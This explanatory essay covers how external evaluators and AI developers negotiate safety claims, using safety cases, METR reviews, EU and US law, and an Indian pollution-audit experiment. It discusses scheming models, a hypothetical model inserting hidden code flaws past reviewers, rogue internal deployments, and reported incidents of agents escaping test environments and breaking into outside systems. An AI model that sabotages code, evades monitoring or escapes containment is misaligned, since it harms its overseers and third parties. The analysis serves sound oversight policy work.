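# Negotiating safety-claim standards between external evaluators and AI developers

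## Safety claims, the parties who negotiate them and what each wants

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Before releasing a new model, they typically state publicly that they have tested it for some serious risk, such as help with making a biological weapon, and that the risk is low enough to go ahead. Many have also published policies on how they make this judgement. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a policy. METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced systems.

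The policies leave much open to interpretation. In the versions METR examined, Anthropic promised to reduce risk to "acceptable levels", and OpenAI promised to hold back a model above a certain capability threshold until its risks were "sufficiently minimized". The developer usually decides what those words mean for a particular model, using evidence that only it holds. An external evaluator is a person or organization outside the developer that tests the system or reviews the developer's reasoning. Unless a law gives the evaluator more power, it sees only what the developer agrees to show, so the two negotiate the terms of the evaluation.

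### A claim and the case for it

A safety claim is a developer's statement that a named system, in a named use, keeps a named risk below a stated level. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the claim is true. The argument is the easiest part to leave out. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defines it as a rule that connects what we know or assume to the claim under investigation.

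Suppose a company wants its model, Heron, to write code for the company's own engineers, but worries that Heron might deliberately put flaws in that code. The company claims that, under its present review system, fewer than one in a thousand deliberate flaws gets past the human reviewers. Its evidence is a test in which Heron was told to hide flaws in 3,000 pieces of code and the reviewers caught every one. If reviewers really missed one flaw in a thousand, they would get through a test of that length without a miss just under 5% of the time. The company argues that the rate in the test is a fair guide to the rate in use because Heron hides flaws as skilfully when instructed as it would unprompted, and reviewers work the same way in the test as on any other day.

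Suppose the reviewers knew they were being tested. That is a defeater, a specific doubt that, if true, breaks a step in a safety case. The 3,000 catches still happened, but people who expect flaws look harder, so the result can no longer be assumed to hold for ordinary work. The company could address the doubt by planting flaws unannounced for a few months.

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to do severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. One step in the argument was that a misaligned model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans. Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, found counter-examples in ordinary accidents. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows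 machines. In August 2012 bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. Nobody was hiding anything in either case. These accidents weaken the argument that a scheming model would need exceptional stealth to use such an opening, though they cannot show that it would find one.

An open defeater, meaning an unresolved doubt about a safety case, does not by itself invalidate the case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which works through a safety case that inherits parts of Google DeepMind's, lists the remaining doubts and treats each as a place where more evidence or argument is needed. How much a doubt weakens a case also depends on the case's other arguments. Many of the listed doubts would defeat a case that rested only on the model's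 inability to do harm, but they matter less in one that also relies on monitoring and other controls.

The safety case comes from British industrial regulation. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its first formal use to the nuclear industry in 1965. According to *Regulatory reform*, by the consultancy Risktec, it spread to other major hazards after the accidents at Flixborough and Seveso in the 1970s. In July 1988, the Piper Alpha disaster in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's official inquiry made 106 recommendations. The first, according to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018), was that regulation should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, in its evaluation of the resulting regime (HSE, 1995), describes the 1992 offshore regulations as carrying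 out some of the inquiry's main recommendations. The railways came under safety case regulations in 1994.

A safety case can also be worthless. RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributed the loss to leaking fuel and an exposed hot pipe. The aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, gives its inspectors an appendix on the shortcomings of the Nimrod safety case. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for the general problem of safety cases written to confirm a decision already made.

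Feakins and colleagues think AI developers could make the same mistake. In the older industries, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired, but in most of the AI work they surveyed, the argument is built once the model exists and release is near. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that a test flight without a crash is only one part of the argument. The timing also affects bargaining, because an evaluator who first sees the argument when the model is finished can ask for little beyond a delay or limits on use.

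### Testing, reviewing and assessing

There are three kinds of outside check, and one organisation may carry out all of them. The headings of METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* show that METR does.

Testing a model means measuring what it can do, or tends to do, under set conditions. METR's list of such evaluations runs from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Someone still has to argue from these measurements that a model is safe.

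Reviewing the developer's argument means checking whether the evidence in the safety case, as written, supports its conclusion. A reviewer can do this without using the model. Barrett and colleagues worked from published documents and had little contact with Google DeepMind; their review took six people about a day a week for three months. A reviewer can also reject a case without believing that the system is dangerous. METR (2026) was judging the reasoning when it found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion of very low risk.

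In an independent risk assessment, the evaluator chooses the question. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they could not have made such a deployment highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. METR chose to assess the company as a whole, as it had announced in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

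Readers often have trouble telling which of the three has taken place. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report that the documents companies publish with a new model sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms and often omit the method. They propose what they call auditing, which would use deep access to non-public information both to check the developer's claims and to evaluate against outside standards. As of December 2025, they did not think anybody was doing this in full.

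### What each party wants

A developer wants to release on time, keep its valuable methods secret and receive a favourable finding. Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict, since the company that competes on capability, speed and market position also decides when its own system is too risky to release. They write that this can put pressure on safety staff to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. But a developer also has reasons to want a good audit that people believe. It can find faults before they cause expensive incidents, reassure hesitant business and government customers, and provide evidence of reasonable care in court. Developers also want to avoid a disaster, even at a rival, because one accident can set back the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power.

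An evaluator wants access, because it can evaluate little without it. It also wants a reputation for being right and to be asked back, which brings in revenue if it is a commercial firm. METR is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, but it uses significant amounts of free model access from the companies it assesses. Even a donor-funded evaluator can therefore lose valuable access if a developer stops cooperating.

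The regulator, where there is one, wants decisions that it can defend afterwards to a court, a minister or an inquiry. In Britain it can cite the settled standard that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". The operator must keep reducing risk until the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. Feakins and colleagues find no comparable established standards in frontier AI, which makes a regulator's decision harder to defend, whichever way it goes. An official who approves a system that later causes harm will have to explain the approval. Refusing a safe system also deprives people of its benefits, but they may never learn what they missed.

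The people who would suffer most from a false claim, users and the general public, are usually not in the room.

### Interest in validity

These motives matter mainly because they determine whether a party would be worse off if a false safety claim were accepted. A party that would be worse off has an interest in validity. The term refers to the party's incentives, not its honesty.

A developer's financial interest in having a false safety claim caught can be strong, weak or missing. Suppose, hypothetically, that releasing an unsafe system would bring its developer $500 million. If there is a 2% chance of an accident that costs the developer $5 billion, the expected loss is $100 million, and the developer can expect to gain $400 million if the false claim passes. If the chance is 20%, the expected loss is $1 billion, and the developer would do better if somebody stopped the release. This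 calculation includes harm to others only to the extent that courts, insurers or customers make the developer pay for it. A manager who expects to leave before anything goes wrong would weigh the gains and losses differently.

The evaluator's interest can be just as weak. Brundage and colleagues cite the Enron and Wirecard scandals as failures that follow when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Something similar can happen even when the evaluator isn't paid. METR writes that in its 2026 pilot, the need for good working relationships with the companies affected the design of the exercise and smaller judgement calls, including how hard it resisted the redaction of confidential passages. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit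 for disclosing these compromises, but evaluators that disclose less may have made just as many.

Evaluators can also be biased toward finding fault. Software companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws, and people paid per flaw have a reason to report doubtful ones. Similarly, an evaluator that has built its reputation on finding developers' mistakes may be reluctant to call a system safe. Such an evaluator is useful for finding defeaters but less reliable at judging whether each one matters.

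Even developers who sincerely want to know whether their system is safe can overlook evidence that it isn't, and so make an unsound safety case. Barrett and colleagues name confirmation bias, alongside conflicted incentives, as a reason developers' own safety cases go wrong.

### What the parties bargain over

The bargaining covers five things, which the Heron example can illustrate:

1. The wording of the claim. Does "deliberate flaw" include one that Heron leaves in place after noticing it?
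2. The evidence standard, which is the agreed rule for which evidence counts and how strong it must be. Are 3,000 trials enough, and do trials count if the reviewers knew about them?
3. Access. Can the evaluator run Heron itself, or only read the company's results?
4. The checking of statements. The company says that every piece of Heron's code goes through review. Who confirms that?
5. Publication. What may the evaluator tell the public, and can the company stop it?

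A concession on one term can undo a gain on another. For example, a company might accept a very strict evidence standard and then word the claim so narrowly that almost any system would meet it.

How far each side will concede depends on what it gets if there is no agreement. In METR's pilot, a company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. Withdrawing would not have counted against the company publicly, while METR would have lost a participant and everything that participant had shared in confidence. Without an agreement, METR can still evaluate a model after release without the developer's involvement, as it has done with models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, the maker of Qwen. That produces a test result but reveals little about what goes on inside the company.

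When the evidence is inconclusive, the party that carries the burden of proof loses. Suppose nobody can establish whether Heron's reviewers looked harder because they knew of the test. The claim stands if the evaluator carries the burden, but if the company carries it, Heron does not write code until a better test is done. The offshore regulations that followed Piper Alpha put the burden on the operator, who has to satisfy the regulator before running the platform. Frontier developers have partly taken on the burden themselves, and METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies. Under OpenAI's policy, the company does not deploy a model above the "High" capability threshold until OpenAI itself decides that the safeguards are sufficient.

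## What an evaluator or a regulator can require

How much a developer has to concede depends first on the law, and five legal powers matter. In the Heron example, a regulator with the power to demand documents can obtain the company's records of its code reviews. The power to test lets the regulator run Heron itself. The power to require an audit lets it make the company bring in an outsider. The power to punish false statements applies if the company claimed that all of Heron's code goes through review when some of it did not. The power to restrict or block release lets the regulator keep Heron out of use even if the company is satisfied with the evidence.

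A regulator's powers are poor substitutes for one another. If a company never planted flaws unannounced, a regulator that can only demand documents will learn only that nobody ran the test. The power to punish lies may not help against a company that truthfully reports doing very little.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission's online edition of the Act sets out these powers in four articles.

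Under *Article 91*, the Commission can demand the documentation that developers must keep and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether they comply. Each request must warn of the fines for "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", so a developer can be fined for leaving something out even if everything it says is true. Suppose Heron's owner hands over the test in which reviewers caught all 3,000 flaws but leaves out an earlier test in which they missed four. The company has broken the rule if the Commission asked for all the tests, but probably not if it asked only for the latest one.

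*Article 92* adds the power to test models. The AI Office can evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is "insufficient" to judge compliance, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through an API, the interface other software uses to reach the model, or through other technical means, "including source code". The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Unlike most outside evaluators, these experts are backed by a public authority that can fine the developer for refusing access.

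*Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with certain duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only after an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". If the developer offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Both sides may prefer this to a long dispute, because the developer avoids an imposed measure and the Commission gets an enforceable promise.

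The Commission can enforce these requests with fines under *Article 101* of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can fine a developer that breaches the Act's rules, refuses to answer, gives a misleading answer, refuses access, or fails to carry out a requested measure. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the developer's case and find that the developer acted "intentionally or negligently". The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

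A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and can put it on the market while the Commission is still reading the developer's answers.

In May 2026, before these powers applied, the Commission had to rely on developers to volunteer access to their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered access to its model GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no access. With the powers in force, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. One set, according to Mondaq, covered safety, security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies and covered copyright and training data.

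The requests followed a series of incidents over the summer. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that an autonomous agent built on two OpenAI models left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. *EU-Kommission* (2026), from the German trade site etailment, reports that the Commission is also building its own secure test environments to examine the most advanced models directly.

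By 9 November the Commission was analysing the companies' replies and had sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO that the Commission was asking because, although the companies had reported incidents, it still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She also said the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A fine can make a company hand over only the records it has kept. Virkkunen said a formal investigation could follow.

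### The Code of Practice and its exceptions

Virkkunen described the use of outside experts to test very capable models as an obligation under the AI Act. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by attacking them as an adversary would, but does not require an outsider to do it. The explicit duty to use outside evaluators is in the Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that developers that don't sign can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign.

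Companies that do sign must get an external evaluation unless one of two exceptions applies. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, a signatory may skip the evaluation if the model is "already proven comparably safe", or if the company cannot secure a qualified evaluator "after reasonable efforts".

The exception for comparable safety could be broad. Suppose an outsider tested Heron last year and the company now wants to release Heron 2. If the two models are alike in the ways that matter, a second evaluation adds little. But someone has to show that they are alike, and the company holds most of the evidence. If only the developer compares them, Heron 2 could be released without an outside check even when a small change in training has had a large effect. The Commission can test the comparison by requesting the underlying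 results under Article 91.

When an outside evaluation goes ahead, the Code entitles the evaluator to "adequate access". The Institute's examples include access to the numerical activity inside the model, its written chains of thought and the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Testing that version is valuable because a model trained to refuse dangerous requests may appear to lack capabilities that a determined user might reach by getting around the refusals.

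Signatories to the Code also recognise that they will often need to adopt methods that are "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk (European Commission, 2025). This gives an evaluator grounds to object to an outdated test. However, the Code lets signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk in their safety frameworks, as long as they justify them.

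### State laws in the United States

No US federal statute gives a regulator the Commission's powers over frontier models. Several states have passed laws, which mainly require developers to publish information.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet the disclosure requirement by reporting that.

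SB 53 also forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The statute creates no power to test a model or hold back its release.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows a similar model. Large developers must publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois goes further with SB 315. From 2028, the developers it covers must undergo an annual outside audit, which is currently voluntary.

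Two California bills introduced in 2025 dealt with those who audit or certify AI developers. AB 1405 proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct. SB 813 proposed that the state recognise private bodies that could certify developers, and that certified developers have some protection from lawsuits over harm from their systems. As introduced, neither bill required developers to accept an audit, but SB 813's legal protection gave them an incentive to accept one. This could have worked well if the certifying bodies were strict, but lenient ones would have given developers that protection in return for very little.

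### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that has not become law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees, where it remained in September. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

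The bill contains two kinds of outside check. One is a yearly compliance audit for large developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor reports whether the developer "has substantially complied" with its own published framework. If Heron's owner promised in its framework to review code "regularly", and did so, it passes. The auditor can recommend improvements in how the company keeps its promises, but does not assess whether the promises were good enough.

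The other check is an assessment of adequacy, which would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the company's framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", so a developer could fail even if it kept every promise it made.

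The bill counts mitigation as "acceptable" if it is enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard does limit risk, but the limit rises with the expected benefits. On a simple expected-value reading, a developer that forecasts $100 billion in benefits could defend a 5% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is only $50 billion. The forecast would probably come from the developer, which has a strong incentive to make it large.

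Much therefore depends on how the verifiers apply the standard. To get a licence, each must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use, and the department must find them adequate. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, sees this as a strength of the bill because methods can change with the technology without Congress having to rewrite the law. A verifier that has committed to a method with the department is also in a better position to refuse when a developer asks for an easier one.

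Auditors and verifiers would have a right to "timely access" to records, staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules, such as requiring a compliance auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. A verifier would have to describe in its report any material limit on its access. A developer that refused access would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation, so a refusal that lasted a year could cost up to $365 million.

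The verifier would send its report to the department and the developer at the same time. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommended fixes, and the verifier would have another seven to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. Ignoring the report would be a violation, but a developer that answered on time and declined to make a fix would not commit any of the violations listed in the bill. The government would have an adverse opinion on file, which could embarrass the developer, but the model could stay in use.

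The Secretary of Commerce could stop it only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in property damage. Only certain causes count, such as help with weapons, cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade control. A verifier that finds such a risk to be imminent must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office, a provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary can renew a final order only on a fresh finding. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must justify the order. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so wilfully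 would be a crime.

The burden of proof therefore falls on the government, so Heron stays in use if nobody can tell whether it is dangerous. In Britain's offshore regime, the burden falls on the operator.

The bill would also bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of laws this clause targets. Supporters of outside review would gain federal verifiers with a right of access, but could not turn to stricter state laws if those verifiers proved weak.

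### False and deceptive claims

The false-statement rules differ in what they cover and in how much fault they require. The FRONTIER Act's rule covers the reports that developers publish with new models, and a developer breaks it only by "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement or conveying a false impression. Article 101 of the AI Act also covers negligence, but it applies only to answers given to the Commission.

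Suppose Heron's owner states that every piece of code goes through review, but an engineer had switched off the check for urgent fixes and no manager looked into it. The Commission could fine the company for negligence if it made that statement in reply to a formal request. If the statement appeared in a FRONTIER Act report instead, the company could answer that it didn't know, which leaves a careless company better protected than one that investigated, found the gap and kept quiet.

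In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act already prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, including by AI companies. To establish deception, the FTC has to show that a claim is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions, but it does not have to prove intent. It can demand documents during an investigation and ask a court to enforce the demand.

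Under the FTC's long-standing doctrine on advertising, a company also needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim when it makes the claim. How much evidence is reasonable depends partly on how much harm the claim would cause if it were false. If the company states how much support it has, it must have at least that much. For example, a company that advertises that "tests show" Heron's reviewers miss fewer than one flaw in a thousand must have tests that show this. If it doesn't, the FTC could win a case against it without proving that Heron is unsafe.

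This is a useful standard of evidence, but a developer can avoid much of it by making vaguer claims. "We take safety extremely seriously," for example, contains almost nothing testable. The remedies are also limited, because the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim under Section 5. It can obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violates it. Facebook's $5 billion penalty in 2019 was for violating a 2012 order. In autumn 2026 the FTC was conducting an industry-wide probe of AI labs, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

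### Voluntary arrangements

The US government has so far preferred voluntary arrangements. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked an order by President Biden that had put reporting duties on AI developers. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order creating a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. The government's interest in reviewing models has returned without the obligation on developers, although PPC Land, a trade news site, called the change "a full circle". Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all welcomed the new order.

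On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is one page long, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies committed to internal controls, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

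Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the outside assessor looks at whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This is narrower than the term "outside auditing" might suggest, because the company decides what is intended, and a weak control can operate as intended and still leave the danger in place. The accord also names no common auditor and no testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, and leaves standards to later meetings among the companies.

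The accord still has some value. A board that has publicly promised an outside assessment will find it awkward to explain why there isn't one. The promise might also gain some legal force. The FTC has often treated a company's breach of its own privacy policy as a deceptive practice, and a company that advertised controls it didn't have could face the same argument.

Developers' own safety frameworks increasingly follow public rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a model document for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the EU Code and also on SB 53. But when the law requires a developer to follow its own framework, each promise it adds is another way to break the law, so its lawyers will tend to prefer short, flexible commitments. One remedy is to set minimum requirements, which the FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department write.

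Testing by government institutes also depends largely on consent, and a developer that gives access voluntarily can withhold its next model. In May 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute was the only public body known to have tested Mythos directly, The Decoder reported, although Britain has no statute requiring Anthropic to allow it. The European Commission had no access, and its power to require access under the AI Act had not yet come into force. At that point, the institute's expertise and working relationship with developers evidently mattered more than the Commission's legal power.

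The table sets out what each instrument supports.

| Instrument | Who may ask | For what | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Documents, access to the model, safety measures, restriction or recall | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | European Commission, from companies that signed | External evaluation, with two exceptions | The developer must show that it complies with the Act in another way |
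| California SB 53 | State attorney general | Published framework, risk summaries, incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State authorities | Published safety protocols, incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | State authorities | Annual outside audit from 2028 | Breach of state law |
| FRONTIER Act (bill only) | Auditors, licensed verifiers, Commerce Department | Records, staff, systems; suspension of a model in an emergency | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an emergency order |
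| FTC Act, Section 5 | Federal Trade Commission | Documents and the evidence behind a public claim | Court enforcement of the demand |
| White House accord | Nobody, as a legal right | Outside assessment of controls | No legal penalty |
| Private contract | The evaluator | Whatever the contract provides | Contract remedies, or the evaluator leaves |

### Standards of proof and duties to publish

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require developers to make claims and publish them. The FRONTIER Act would similarly require a published report with each new model. Developers have to describe their assessments without lying about them, but they can satisfy all three requirements by accurately describing a poor assessment. Publication still helps, because outsiders can criticise a method only if they know what it was, and because a regulator can check a specific public statement. But a developer's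 compliance with SB 53 is very weak evidence that its model is safe.

Three of the instruments set a standard that evidence can fail to meet. The FTC's doctrine requires a reasonable basis for factual claims. The Code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art methods and justify their criteria. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would assess whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk. None of these instruments specifies a number, such as the highest acceptable false-pass rate (the chance that an unsafe system passes the agreed test), so Heron's owner could not use them to determine whether 3,000 trials were enough.

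Lawmakers have good reasons to leave the number out. Tests for frontier models change quickly, and a figure written into a statute in 2026 might be useless or harmful by 2028. But somebody else then has to set the number, and if a regulator or a licensed verifier doesn't, the developer and its evaluator will settle it between themselves.

### What a private evaluator can require

A private evaluator has none of the five powers in its own right. It can insist on what its contract provides, what the law entitles it to, and whatever the developer will concede to keep it from leaving.

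An evaluator's rights usually depend on a contract. Brundage and colleagues found that developers typically grant access to non-public information under custom agreements whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Anthropic's plan for embedded assessors, who work inside the company, is more generous, and Tom's Guide reports that they would have access comparable to an employee's. But Anthropic acknowledges that standards for their access and reporting are still unsettled, and an assessor who loses access halfway through can enforce only what the agreement contains.

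The law can strengthen an evaluator's position without giving it a right of access. Suppose an evaluator asks to run Heron without its safety training and the company refuses. If the company has signed the EU Code, the evaluator can cite the Code's provision on access. The evaluator can't fine the company, but refusing looks risky because the Commission may later ask, under threat of fines, how the company dealt with its evaluators.

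An evaluator's threat to walk away is only as strong as the developer's need for that particular evaluator. Where no law requires an evaluation, the developer loses a favourable report and perhaps some credibility if the evaluator leaves. Where a law requires one, as SB 315 will from 2028, the developer needs a replacement, so the threat is strong only if other qualified evaluators would insist on the same terms. Under the EU Code, walking away could even help the developer, because if every qualified evaluator turns down an unreasonable contract, the company may argue that it made reasonable efforts and could not find anyone. Evaluators who refuse such terms should therefore record what they were offered and why they declined, in case the AI Office asks.

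## Choosing and paying the evaluator

In frontier AI, the developer usually chooses the evaluator before anyone argues about evidence. Suppose two firms could evaluate Heron. One would insist on planting flaws unannounced for three months, and the other would accept the existing 3,000 trials. If the company hires the second firm, it avoids an argument over the evidence, and nobody may ever ask whether the reviewers knew about the test.

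However carefully the evaluator and the company write the evidence standard, the evaluator will still have to make judgement calls, such as whether a reviewer's vague comment counts as catching a flaw. An evaluator that hopes the company will hire it again next year has a reason to make those calls in the company's favour, and it can do so without writing anything false.

### The Gujarat experiment

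The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the evaluator comes from pollution control in India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Since 1996 the state had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. For the factories in the study, a private auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and reported to the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor.

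The safeguards were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Yet factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

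The sample was all 473 factories subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
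3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of factories under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73% of these factories as just under the limit (75% to 100% of it). The colleges found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

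Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass, though they still reported suspiciously many factories as just under the particle limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at factories whose business they could not compete for. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues note that the regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an accurate report. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off water or electricity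 to about a tenth of the factories. Accurate reports might have much less effect where nobody can act on them.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so they could not measure the effect of each one. They have weaker, non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because reported pollution jumped just as those payments began. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Re-measurement is a weak deterrent if a factory can still pick its auditor, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment also achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

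### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to other sectors. The payment arrangements are the easiest part to copy, because a fund can pay for an AI evaluation just as it can for a chimney test, and can set the fee in advance.

Random assignment is harder in AI because there are few evaluators. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the factories. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of organisations that assess AI, has twelve members, and they don't all do the same work. If only three of them can judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, a developer can stay on good terms with all three, and a lottery among them would change little. Having an outside body assign the evaluator would still help, because the developer could no longer dismiss an evaluator to get a better report.

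Re-measurement would work only partly for Heron. A second team could rerun 600 of Heron's 3,000 trials, the same 20% as in Gujarat, and check whether the reviewers caught the flaws. That could expose an evaluator who invented or misread results. But no instrument can measure whether Heron is safe the way one can measure particles in a chimney. If the reviewers knew about both tests, the second team would repeat the first team's mistake.

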